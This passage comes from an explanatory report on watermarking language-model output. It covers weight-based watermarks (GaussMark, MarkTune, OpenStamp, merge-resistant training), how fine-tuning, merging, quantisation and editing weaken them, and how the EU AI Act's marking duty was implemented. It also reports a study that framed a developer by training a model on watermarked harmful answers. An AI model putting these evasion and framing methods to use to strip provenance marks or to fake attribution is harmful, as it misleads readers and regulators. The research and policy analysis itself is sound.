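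Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to affect a developer that trains a new model from scratch on web pages, since all the model's weights are trained on text from many sources. The risk is greater for people who adapt released models. Most newly adapted models now start from Qwen, and many people use LoRA because it needs less memory. Someone who fine-tunes one Qwen model on another's output may create the conditions for subliminal learning without knowing it, particularly if the dataset has no record of its source. Choosing a teacher from a different model family should reduce the risk.

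The dispute is not settled. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results by fine-tuning OpenAI's models through the company's service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether their explanation applies to it.

### Whether quality makes origin unimportant

If a text is accurate and well written, it may not matter to a developer whether a person or a machine wrote it. Good evidence supports part of this view. *Recycling the Web* reports better overall performance from a mixture of equal parts web text and synthetic text. *It's All Training* sets out a fully synthetic training recipe. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering seems to matter little when a developer has enough computing power, though it predicts that filtering will remain important when computing power is scarce. Its experiments covered only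 one type of model and stopped before chat training.

However, developers have more control over synthetic data they generate themselves than over machine text they find on the web. They choose the model, the source material and the instructions, and can start again if the results are poor. With an anonymous web page, they don't know how the text was produced and have to rely on a quality filter, and there are signs that these filters respond to style as well as substance.

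Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, told a Qwen model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and keep the information the same. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two from NVIDIA. All three gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages failed before the rewrite but passed after it.

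Part of the problem is the scores the classifiers learned from. The researchers asked people to rate 100 of the documents whose scores had changed most, with the same instructions Hugging Face had given Llama. The human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's.

A bias of this size could matter a great deal when a filter keeps so little. Suppose the filter passes 8% of human pages and 14% of machine ones. It would keep 56,000 human pages and 42,000 machine pages from the million in the earlier example, raising the machine share from 30% to 43%. This is probably too pessimistic, since much of the machine text on the web is spam that nobody has polished to look like Wikipedia. But a developer cannot assume that a quality filter will lower the machine share.

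Some filters learned from machine text. *Gaperon* (2025) explains that DCLM, a widely used classifier, was trained to separate ordinary web pages from "good" examples, which were popular explanations from a Reddit forum and synthetic instructions. *GneissWeb* (2025) used the same classifier and another that had also learned from synthetic text. Training on such examples can strongly bias search software. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes a search model that ranked human passages higher after training on human text, and machine passages higher after training on a machine-written version of the same collection.

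*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that quality filters help mainly by removing the worst pages, and that the pages they keep do not closely resemble the good examples. That makes the filters useful against spam and garbled text, whoever wrote it, but much less so against a well-written mistake. Suppose a model invents a date for a battle and fifty websites publish differently worded articles that repeat it. FineWeb's duplicate check looks for pages that share most of their five-word sequences, so it would probably keep all fifty, and a quality classifier might rate them all highly. Only someone who knew where the articles came from could tell that they shared a single source.

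## Watermarks built into released weights, 2023 to 2026

A developer who does not control the sampling software has to change the model's weights to mark its text, so that the model's probabilities favour certain words and any ordinary sampling program produces marked text. The watermark also has to survive routine quantisation, fine-tuning and merging.

### Training a model to imitate watermarked text

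Models trained on watermarked text pick up a weaker version of the watermark, as Meta's researchers found with TextSeal. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attempt to produce this effect on purpose. The "teacher" was Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and sampling software that favours a secret green list of tokens, and the "student" was a copy of the same model without that software.

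In one version, the researchers gave both models about 160 million tokens of ordinary web text and compared their probabilities at every position. After "The last ferry leaves at", the student might give "six" a probability of 0.25, while the teacher's software raises it to 0.57 because "six" is green. Training adjusts the student's weights to move its probability towards 0.57. In the other version, the teacher generated 640,000 watermarked passages and the student trained on them like any other text. This requires only the teacher's output, so the two models can have different sizes and vocabularies.

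The student has no key, so it has to memorise which tokens are green. This is easy if the green list never changes. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000 lists if the previous token determines the list, and about a billion if the previous two tokens do. The table gives the chance that unmarked text would score as high as a typical passage of 200 tokens.

| What determines the green list | Teacher with watermarking software | Student with ordinary sampling |
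|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one fixed list) | 6 in 10¹⁶ | 2 in 10¹⁷ |
| The previous token | 4 in 10¹⁸ | 7 in 10⁹ |
| The previous two tokens | 9 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10 |

Training the last student five times longer reduced its figure from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 80, so it was still learning, but slowly.

The watermark made the text less natural. Measured with a larger Llama 2 model, perplexity was 11.8 for the unmarked model's text and 17.6 for text from the student that learned the previous-token lists. The teacher's software had already raised perplexity to 16.5, so most of the increase came from the strong green-list setting, not from the training.

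The watermark remained detectable under every common sampling setting Gu and colleagues tried, and it was strongest when the software always picked the most likely token. But it disappeared when they trained the student model further on ordinary text. They suggested using the method for chat models, which they thought people were less likely to fine-tune, but people do fine-tune chat models, including to remove their safeguards.

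Gu and colleagues also showed that someone can use this kind of training to frame a developer. Llama 2's chat version refused every harmful request in their test. They trained the Alpaca model on watermarked answers from that version, and Alpaca then gave harmful answers to 71% of the requests. The watermark in the typical harmful answer was strong enough that unmarked text would match it only once in 500 cases. They concluded that a watermark can show that a machine wrote a text but should not be used to blame a particular model.

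### Secret noise in the weights

A developer can also add a watermark without training. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) did this in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* by changing the biases in a model's last layer. A bias is a number that the model adds to a token's raw score regardless of context. For each token in the vocabulary, the developer draws a small random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε and adds it to that token's bias. The list of these random numbers is the watermark's key.

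Suppose the random number is +0.7 for "six", −0.4 for "midnight" and +0.1 for "noon", and the other tokens stay the same on balance. The probability of "six" rises from 0.25 to about 0.44, and that of "midnight" falls from 0.40 to about 0.24. To test a text, the detector adds up these secret numbers for the different tokens in it. The total averages zero for text written without the key. If the model could choose freely among many equally likely words, each token would add about ε² on average. With ε at 0.6, a marked text with 100 different tokens would total about 36, while unmarked text would vary by about 6 either side of zero. Real sentences give the model much less choice, so the signal is weaker.

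Christ and colleagues proved that this watermark is "unremovable", but only under strict assumptions:

- The original biases are secret, and the person altering the model can do no better than guess that they lie somewhere around the released ones.
- That person changes only the biases in the last layer.
- The model's writing gets worse as its biases move further from the originals.

The proof is geometric. With n tokens in the vocabulary, the secret change has a size of about √n and points in one direction in a space of n dimensions. Someone who doesn't know the direction has to make a change nearly √n times larger to undo it, which ruins the text. For a vocabulary of 50,000, √n is about 224, although the formula leaves out constant factors.

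Christ and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions exclude anyone with independent knowledge of good writing, because such a person could train another model. The assumptions also exclude ordinary fine-tuning, which changes weights throughout the model and draws on new human text, so a user could erase an "unremovable" watermark by accident.

In tests on two of Meta's OPT models, the detector caught at least 80% of the smaller model's responses of about 300 tokens when ε was 0.5 or more. The mathematical guarantee is weaker at this length. With ε at 0.3, it applies only to responses with at least about 125 different tokens, and most had fewer than 100.

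Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, extended the idea to weights inside the model. The developer adds bell-curve noise to one block of weights in one layer and keeps a record of the noise as the key. To test a text, the detector runs the original model over it and computes how much a small increase in each of those weights would raise the text's probability. These numbers form a list called the gradient. The noise makes some texts more probable, and the marked model writes those texts more often, so the gradient for a marked text tends to match the noise. The score is:

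ψ = (noise · gradient) / (σ × length of the gradient)

The dot means multiplying each pair of numbers and adding the results, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the developer changes three weights by 0.02, −0.01 and 0.01, σ is 0.01, and the gradient for a text is 3, −1 and 2. The top of the fraction is 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.09. The length of the gradient is √(9 + 1 + 4), or about 3.74, so the bottom is 0.01 × 3.74 = 0.0374, and ψ is 0.09 / 0.0374, or about 2.4. In practice the developer changes millions of weights.

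For any text written without the key, ψ follows a standard bell curve, whoever wrote it, because the noise was equally likely to point in any direction. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false positive rate of 1%, whereas the makers of a trained classifier such as Pangram can only estimate that rate from samples. But the 1% is an average over all the keys the developer might have drawn, and a released model has only one. If that key happens to match one person's style, the detector could repeatedly flag that person's writing.

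The guarantee does not cover the detection rate, which is the share of marked texts that the detector catches. Block and colleagues could prove results about this rate only for a simplified model, so it has to be measured in experiments.

### Durability under ordinary changes

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) argued that a watermark for open-weight models should also be judged by its durability, or how well it survives later changes to the weights. Earlier researchers had ignored durability, tested only fine-tuning or made unrealistic assumptions about what users do. The ETH Zurich group watermarked Llama 2 7B in several ways, applied common changes and had each resulting model write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table shows the percentage of passages detected at a false positive rate of 5%.

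| Change to the model | Distilled green list | Noise in last-layer biases | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 98 | 99 | 97 |
| Half of the weights set to zero (pruning) | 100 | not tested | 97 |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50 | 93 | 68 |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55 | 51 | 66 |
| Fine-tuned on web text, 500 steps | 35 | 24 | 48 |
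| Fine-tuned on web text, 2,500 steps | 22 | 23 | 29 |

Quantisation and pruning did little harm to the watermark, probably because both are designed to change a model's output as little as possible, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it. With 100 passages per test, a figure near 50% could be off by about 10 points either way, but the drops after fine-tuning are far larger.

A detector with these rates would be of little use in practice. Suppose the fine-tuned model with a distilled green list wrote 100 of 1,000 articles and people wrote the rest. If the detector caught 22% of the model's articles and wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, it would flag 22 machine-written articles and 45 human-written ones.

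The noise in the last-layer biases did best in the merging test, keeping about 71% of its original strength. But most popular open models have no such biases, so a developer would have to add them to hold the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues do not consider a watermark durable if it depends on an optional part.

LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, did less damage. After 2,500 steps on mathematics, all three watermarks stayed above 94% when tested on news articles. The damage was greater on mathematical text, the subject of the fine-tuning. A law firm that fine-tunes a watermarked model on contracts may therefore weaken the watermark most in the contracts it generates.

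Longer training on watermarked text helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models to imitate a green list over about 9 billion tokens, more than 200 times the usual amount. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector still caught 91% of texts from a model that had learned the watermark from the start of its training, compared with 48% from one with the usual short training, at a false positive rate of 1%. After the same amount of fine-tuning on web text, the rates were 57% and 47%. Doing this for a large commercial model would be expensive, and the GPT-2 results may not apply to one.

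### Training for detection and quality together

GaussMark's noise is random, so some of it damages the writing without making the watermark easier to detect. A developer who adds more noise gets a stronger signal but worse text. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, start with a little of this noise and then improve it by training. The model writes passages, the GaussMark detector scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to raise the score. This is reinforcement learning, the same approach developers use to train models to solve mathematics problems, with the detector's score as the reward. A second term protects the quality of the writing:

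goal = average detector score − λ × average surprise on human-written text

The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Developers who use reinforcement learning usually keep a model close to its original version, but adding a watermark means changing the model. Zhao and colleagues therefore required the model to stay good at predicting human text instead. When they tried the usual constraint at similar text quality, the detector caught 79.6% of passages, hardly more than GaussMark's 78.8%.

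In the test, Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, continued 500 news openings for 200 tokens each. The false positive rate was 1%, and perplexity was measured with a larger Qwen model.

| Method | Location of the watermark | Texts detected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | none | 1.0% | 4.92 |
| SynthID-Text | sampling software | 98.6% | 5.05 |
| Distilled green list | weights | 76.2% | 5.54 |
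| GaussMark | weights | 78.8% | 5.16 |
| MarkTune | weights | 96.4% | 5.04 |

On an unaltered model, MarkTune comes close to Google's watermark without controlling the sampling. Its detection rate rose with the length of the text, from 41.4% at 50 tokens to 73.6% at 100 and 99.2% at 400. When the false positive rate was lowered to 0.01%, MarkTune detected 80.0% of the 200-token passages, while GaussMark detected 48.4%.

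Later changes to the model reduced detection more. The detection rate fell from 96.4% to 75.4% after quantisation to 8 bits, 83.8% after pruning a fifth of the weights, and 58.4% after an equal merge. The writing stayed nearly as good in all three cases, so users would have no reason to notice or avoid the change.

MarkTune's drop after quantisation is surprising, because Gloaguen and colleagues found that other watermarks survived even 4-bit quantisation almost intact. MarkTune may depend on finer adjustments that rounding distorts, or the smaller Qwen model may be more sensitive. The result matters because people download quantised models far more often than merged ones.

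MarkTune's signal weakened no faster than GaussMark's under LoRA fine-tuning on web text, and since it started stronger, much of it remained after 1,500 steps. Zhao and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning of the finished model, the change that did the most damage in the Zurich experiments.

A developer could also give each recipient a copy with a different key. When Zhao and colleagues tested one copy's text with ten wrong keys, the detector flagged between 0.8% and 1.4% of it, about the false positive rate they had set. The right key could therefore show which copy produced a text, but if the recipient had passed that copy on, the key could not show who had used it.

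### A watermark that follows meaning

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, put a version of the green list into a model's final layer. This layer converts the model's internal representation of the text so far into a raw score for every token. The developer adds a correction to it, made by multiplying three matrices (tables of numbers):

1. The first rearranges the internal representation so that passages with similar meanings end up close together.
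2. The second uses the position in that arrangement to choose among a fixed set of green lists. In practice it often blends several.
3. The third raises the raw scores of the tokens on the chosen lists.

Because meaning determines which tokens are green, a reworded sentence will often have the same green tokens as the original. After a language model paraphrased the watermarked texts, the detector identified 90.7% of those from Llama 2 7B and 79.1% of those from Mistral 7B. The best competing method built into weights detected 72.4% and 71.5%, respectively.

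For each token in a text, OpenStamp's detector divides the token's probability under the marked model by its probability under the original model and takes the logarithm. If the marked model gives "six" a probability of 0.57 and the original gives it 0.25, choosing "six" adds 0.82. If the marked model gives "midnight" 0.12 and the original gives it 0.40, choosing "midnight" subtracts 1.20. The score is the average over the whole text, and a high score suggests that the marked model wrote it.

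Bakshi and colleagues tested 500 news continuations of 200 tokens each at a false positive rate of 1%. On Llama 2 7B, OpenStamp detected at least 99.9% of them. At similar text quality, a watermark that adds noise to the last-layer biases detected about 87%, and GaussMark and a distilled green-list watermark each detected between 45% and 55%. MarkTune was not among the baselines. Quantisation to 4 or 8 bits made no real difference to OpenStamp on either model.

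They also fine-tuned the marked Llama 2 on Alpaca's instructions and answers, an ordinary way to turn a base model into an assistant.

| Method | News articles detected | Answers to instructions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Noise in last-layer biases | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| OpenStamp | 100.0% | 69.9% |

As in the Zurich experiments, the watermarks weakened most in the kind of text the models had been fine-tuned to write, which for an assistant includes most of what people use it for.

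Unlike GaussMark, OpenStamp has no fixed false positive rate. The typical score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so a threshold chosen on news articles could wrongly flag more text of another kind. The method also works only if the developer keeps the original final layer secret, which rules out models whose weights are already public. Bakshi and colleagues published marked versions of four popular open models, but if the unmarked weights are also public, these versions can serve only as demonstrations.

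### Surviving a merge

Some of the Zurich group went on to design a watermark for merged models. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, start with the teacher-and-student method and add a simulated merge to each training step:

temporary model = α × student + (1 − α) × original

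The software picks α at random between 0.1 and 1, checks how closely the temporary model matches the watermarked teacher, and adjusts the student to improve the match. The student therefore learns a watermark that works both at full strength and when another model's weights dilute it. Training a model with 8 billion weights this way took about 48 GPU-hours (graphics processors multiplied by the hours they ran), compared with 16 for standard training.

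The researchers watermarked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned one copy on German and another on mathematics. Merging two such models is a common way to combine their skills. The table shows the percentage of texts detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Language or subject of the text | German copy alone | Mathematics copy alone | Equal merge | Equal merge, standard watermark training |
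|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33.8 | 36.1 | 47.0 | 34.8 |
| German | 17.1 | 39.8 | 70.4 | 21.6 |
| Mathematics | 28.5 | 24.4 | 53.0 | 8.3 |

With the new training, merging two fine-tuned copies of a model partly restored the watermark they had both inherited. Fine-tuning had damaged different parts of it in each copy.

The gains were larger when the researchers merged a marked model with the unmarked original in equal parts. Detection of a watermark distilled from Aaronson's scheme fell to about 7% after standard training but stayed at about 88% with the new method. Detection of GaussMark, which the researchers did not adapt, fell from 89% to 34%. On a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, the new method raised detection of a distilled green list only from 27.4% to 44.8%.

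Fine-tuning remains the main weakness. The detector caught 98.0% of English texts before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning without any merging, it caught between 17% and 54% across three specialist copies and three kinds of text. Scharff and colleagues credit an earlier method, PRO (2025), with improving durability under fine-tuning.

The watermark also made the model perform worse before any merging. The perplexity of the model's English text rose from 3.81 to 5.69, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 85.0% to 81.9%. Standard watermark training had similar effects.

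Results from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method. In tests on news text with unaltered Llama 2 7B and a 1% false positive rate, Zhao and colleagues detected GaussMark 71.2% of the time, while Bakshi and colleagues detected it 84.6% of the time in one test. Each group chose its own noise strength, and stronger noise makes any of these watermarks easier to detect. The main tests used models with 3 to 8 billion weights, while some of the most capable open-weight models have a trillion or more.

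### Limits that better durability would not remove

Even a perfectly durable watermark would mark only text from models released after a developer adopted it. Unmarked copies of BLOOM, Llama 3.1 and many Qwen models are already on private machines. For example, a watermark in a later Llama would not mark CopyCop's text if its operators kept using the model they already have.

Each developer also has to choose to add a watermark. Drafts of European rules on marking AI-generated content proposed putting watermarks in weights, but a developer that does so gets slightly worse text from its model and, like a hosted provider that watermarks, risks losing users to a rival that doesn't. Most newly adapted models start from Qwen, so a watermark in Llama alone would not cover them.

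Someone also has to hold the key and run the detector, possibly for many years after the release. GaussMark, MarkTune and OpenStamp all require running the original model over each text, which takes much more computation than counting green words. An editor who suspected that an article was machine-written would have to send it to every developer that marks its models, and each additional detector would raise the chance of a false match. If 20 developers each ran a detector with a 1% false positive rate, and their errors were independent, a human-written article would have an 18% chance of at least one false match. Lowering each rate to 0.01% would cut that chance to 0.2%, but every detector would miss more machine text.

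A developer could also add a watermark and keep the detector private, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that a release is unmarked. The developer could then use the detector to filter its own training data. In the earlier example of a million web pages, half of the text from the company's model came from unmarked downloaded copies, and filtering lowered the machine-written share only from 30% to 26.5%. If a watermark in the weights also let the company find half of the pages from those copies, the share would fall to about 24%.

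## The European duty to mark text and the models it misses, 2025 to 2026

Until 2026, companies could choose whether to watermark their models' text, and most did not. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* listed OpenAI's text watermark as an unreleased research project and found no text watermark at several competitors. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act then made marking compulsory. Companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video have to mark the output so that software can recognise it, and give people a way to check for the mark.

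The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The deadline depends on when the system came to market, so a company that launched a new chatbot in September 2026 had to mark its text immediately, even if the chatbot ran on a Llama model from 2024.

### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July, explain how it reads the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. A company's marks and detector together have to meet four requirements:

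- Effective: people can use the detector to find out that the company's system produced a text.
- Reliable: the detector tells the system's output from other text under normal conditions.
- Robust: it still does so after ordinary editing or a deliberate attack.
- Interoperable: it works alongside other companies' marks and detectors.

Companies have to meet these requirements only as far as is technically feasible, and they may take cost into account. The feasibility limit matters for text because no known watermark survives heavy rewriting.

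The Commission does not require marks on source code, single words, captions or messages that only machines read. It also exempts machine translation and light editing, such as correcting grammar. Summaries need a mark, as do paraphrases that change the style and meaning of the original. The output of a system that rewrites news articles with a new political slant, as CopyCop's does, would therefore need a mark even if the original articles were written by humans.

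Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that use AI to tell readers when a model has written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It resembles BLOOM's disclosure clause but is much narrower. No label is needed if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a newspaper can therefore publish an entirely machine-written article without telling its readers, while an email that a chatbot has only proofread may carry a hidden watermark.

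A company that breaks either rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum fine would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €60,000 for a small host with a turnover of €2 million.

### Why open-source systems are covered and models are not

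The AI Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50. A developer that gives away a complete chatbot has the same duty to mark the chatbot's text as a company that sells one.

A language model becomes a complete system only when someone adds software that takes a prompt, runs the model and returns the text. The European Commission treats a free and open-source model as a component, like a dataset or a software tool, and concludes that its provider has no duty under Article 50. It still encourages developers to build marking into their models to help the companies that use them. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, marking may also be part of the safety measures that other articles require.

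This division fits the technology fairly well. SynthID-Text and similar watermarks work in the sampling software, so the law puts the duty on whoever supplies that software as part of a finished product. But Alibaba can therefore publish the weights of a Qwen model without a mark, and has no duty to add one. If it published the same weights inside a ready-made chat program, the program would probably count as a system, and Alibaba would have to mark the program's output.

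### Three cases

The simplest case is a developer with its own app. The French company Mistral offers its models to the public through an assistant called Vibe. As the assistant's provider, Mistral has to mark the text it generates, whether or not users pay. A developer in China or the United States has the same duty if it offers its app in the EU.

In the second case, a company hosts someone else's open-weight model. Suppose a firm in Lyon downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models and sells a letter-writing assistant under its own brand. The firm is the provider and has to mark the letters, while Alibaba has no duty to mark them. The European Commission lets the firm rely on a mark added by the model's developer or a specialist supplier, but the firm must still show that the mark meets the legal requirements. If another company retrains the assistant and sells it under a new name, that company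 becomes the provider of a new system and has its own duty to mark the text.

It is less clear whether a host is a provider if it sells only raw access to the model through an API. That depends on whether its service counts as an AI system or just supplies a part for other people's systems. A customer who uses the API to build a public chatbot is plainly a provider. OpenAI and Mistral both leave the decision about marking to their API customers.

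A company can also be a provider when it builds a tool only for itself. A newspaper that sets up Llama on its own servers to draft articles has put a system into service for its own use, so it has to mark the drafts. An exemption covers strictly technical material that stays inside a company, but articles for publication would not qualify.

The third case is a person who downloads Qwen's weights and runs them at home with llama.cpp, the free program that made LLaMA work on laptops. The Commission explains that the Act exempts people from a user's duties when their activity is purely personal, such as when students use AI for homework. This exemption does not cover the provider of a system, but here there may be no provider. Alibaba supplied a model, the programmers of llama.cpp supplied a tool, and the person combined them without offering the result to anyone, so probably nobody has to mark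 the text.

If that person begins to sell articles regularly, the activity becomes professional. Article 50(4) then requires a label on articles about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed them and someone takes responsibility for them. Putting a system together for paid work might also make the person a provider, because the Act's definition includes individuals. Even if the law applies, a regulator would have trouble checking compliance. It can test a public chatbot by asking for a few paragraphs and running the company's detector on them, but it cannot do this with a model on a private computer.

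The law applies to organisations outside the EU if they direct machine-written content at people inside it. CopyCop's operators would therefore have duties for any site aimed at EU readers. They are unlikely to label their articles, since they invent journalists to hide where the articles come from.

### How the Code of Practice changed

The Act leaves the technical details to a voluntary code. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and regulators then focus on whether they follow it. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance another way and can expect more questions from regulators.

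The first draft of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in December 2025, would have required developers of open-weight models to put marks into the weights. The second draft still put a duty on model providers, but the final version of June 2026 only "encouraged" them to implement watermarking at the model level. The Code uses "encouraged" for voluntary measures and "will" for those that signatories must carry out.

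One likely reason for the retreat is that the Code is meant to help companies comply with Article 50(2), which does not bind someone who publishes only a model. The technology was also a poor basis for a legal requirement. In the Zurich group's experiments, fully fine-tuning a marked model on ordinary web text left detectors able to catch fewer than a third of its texts, even at a false positive rate of 5%.

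Model developers can still sign the Code voluntarily. If they show that their marks and detectors meet its standards, companies that build on their models can use this as part of their own evidence. A developer that wants European businesses to choose its weights therefore has some reason to mark them.

The Code also normally requires signatories to forbid their users to tamper with the signed metadata that records a file's origin. For systems and models under open-source licences, signatories need only alert users in the documentation that they should leave the metadata alone. This rule adds no restrictions to open-source licences, whereas BigScience had tried to bind later users through BLOOM's licence. The rule makes little difference to plain text, which has no metadata to remove.

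### The rules for plain text

Under the Code, most files need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, but plain text needs only the watermark. The Commission requires signatories to watermark passages longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, though it accepts that detection may be less reliable than in very long text. A news summary would usually be long enough, but many product reviews and most social media posts would not. An operation that floods a forum with short messages, as GPT-4chan did, could use a compliant service and still produce mostly unmarked posts.

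Under the Code, a log of the model's output may supplement a watermark but cannot replace it. "Forensic" detectors, such as Pangram and Binoculars, look for machine writing without relying on a mark. When the Code was published, these methods were not mature enough to meet the legal requirements. Signatories may offer such a detector as an extra, and they may restrict its results to verified experts.

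Signatories may also restrict access to their watermark detectors for plain text until the technology improves, but they should still give access to experts, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups. This exception seems to conflict with the Commission's guidelines, under which a mark is not enough without an available detector and people who may come across the content should be able to check it. An ordinary reader who doubts a news article may have no access to a company's detector, though a teacher may be able to use it through a school.

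Aaronson told EUobserver he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still lacked effective detectors (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

### What the companies did

Anthropic says about 190 organisations have signed the Code. Information Age's *Anthropic’s Claude to watermark AI-generated text* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among those that agreed to it. The three companies in the table took quite different approaches.

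| Company | Text from its own apps | Text through its API | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Marked worldwide, starting with new models | Marked in the same way | Detection API promised in August |
| OpenAI | Marked for eligible users in the EU | Marked if the customer turns it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Mistral | Always marked in Vibe | Marked if the customer turns it on | Anyone, through a public web page |

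Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company wrote that it marks text everywhere because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It planned to add the watermark to older models over the following months. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from every Claude product carries the watermark. Anthropic can promise this because it runs the models or controls how its partners run them, and a developer that publishes weights gives up that control.

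Many users objected, though Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) noted that Google appeared to have been marking Gemini's text already. Part of the complaint is that Anthropic marks more than the law requires. It marks Claude's translations, for example, although the Commission exempts them. Claude chooses every word of a translation, but when it proofreads a document it chooses only a few, which may leave too little watermark to detect. Finding the mark does not show whether Claude invented the content, translated it or heavily edited someone else's draft.

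OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain on 5 October, having held back an earlier one partly for fear of losing customers. Information Age had reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both likely to apply the rules worldwide, but OpenAI made the watermark the default only in the EU. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company wanted to learn from use in one region first. The same ChatGPT model may therefore produce marked text for a student in Paris and unmarked text for one in London.

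Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* appeared on 2 December, the last day of the transition period. Vibe marks text from all the language models it hosts, including other developers' models. Marking is off by default in the API because some customers may want to use their own watermark. Customers who run Mistral's software on their own servers can use the same marking tools, but have to create their own secret keys and keep them safe to recognise old text later. Mistral cannot check that text unless they share the keys.

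SpaceX's AI division, which makes Grok, chose the opposite default for its API. According to its *Output Watermarking*, the API adds an invisible watermark to Grok's text unless a customer's administrators opt out. Defaults probably have a large effect, since many customers never change them. An opt-out service will mark text from customers who haven't thought about the law, which an opt-in service would leave unmarked.

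Google already had SynthID-Text, which the proofreading company Vappingo reports covers text from the Gemini app and website. Meta signed the Code, which commits it to marking the text of its own AI services but not Llama's weights. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not among the companies that Information Age names. If they offer chat apps in the EU, they must mark the apps' text whether or not they sign, but the law does not require them to mark the weights that many other people run.

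### How well OpenAI's watermark works

OpenAI tested textGrain with the detector set to a false positive rate of 1%. According to Rijo, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. The detection rate was "substantially lower" for subjects that leave less choice of words, such as mathematics.

At 200 tokens, the length at which the Code begins to require a watermark, the detector misses about one in five unedited psychology passages. Changing 25% of the words reduced detection to 17%. The drop may not have been from exactly 80%, because detection also depends on the length and subject of the passages, but 17% is still a poor rate for text that has only been revised.

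Editing weakens the watermark so much because the software uses the preceding words when it chooses each new one. In SynthID-Text, the detector can check a token properly only if that token and the four before it are unchanged. If someone replaces a random quarter of the tokens, all five survive with probability 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so the detector loses about three quarters of its evidence. If textGrain also relies on the preceding few words, editing will weaken its watermark in the same way.

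Editing also raises the share of the detector's flags that are wrong. If ChatGPT wrote 100 of a school's 1,000 short essays, the detector would wrongly flag 9 human essays whether or not the ChatGPT essays were edited, but editing would cut its correct flags from 80 to 17. About a third of all flags would then be wrong. This supports OpenAI's decision to withhold the detector from the general public for now, though that decision also leaves outsiders little chance to test the company's figures.

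The Code lists word substitution, paraphrasing and translation among the ordinary changes that a mark should withstand as far as technically feasible. It sets no minimum detection rate, and signatories can use their own tests until regulators agree on common ones. OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Regulators will have to decide whether a detection rate of 17% is a failure to comply or the best that anyone can do.

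Mistral's watermark, like Meta's TextSeal, is a form of Aaronson's scheme that varies the secret keys. The company's paper *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. These rates look better than OpenAI's, but the two companies used different tests. A shared set of passages and edits would allow a fair comparison.

### A hundred hosts of one model

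Open-weight models create a further problem even when every host obeys the law. Suppose a hundred companies host the same Qwen model, and each watermarks its text with its own secret key. Each company's detector can detect only that company's text, so someone who wants to know whether an article came from the model has to try all hundred detectors.

The risk of a false match also grows with the number of detectors, which increases when several developers mark their models. The table assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. Its last column gives the length at which a green-list watermark would be detected in about half of marked texts, assuming that half of the vocabulary is green and that 65% of the tokens in those texts are green.

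| Keys tried | Chance of a false match if each detector has a 1% false positive rate | Rate each detector needs to keep the total at 1% | Length needed for detection at that stricter rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 60 tokens |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 154 tokens |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.001% | 202 tokens |

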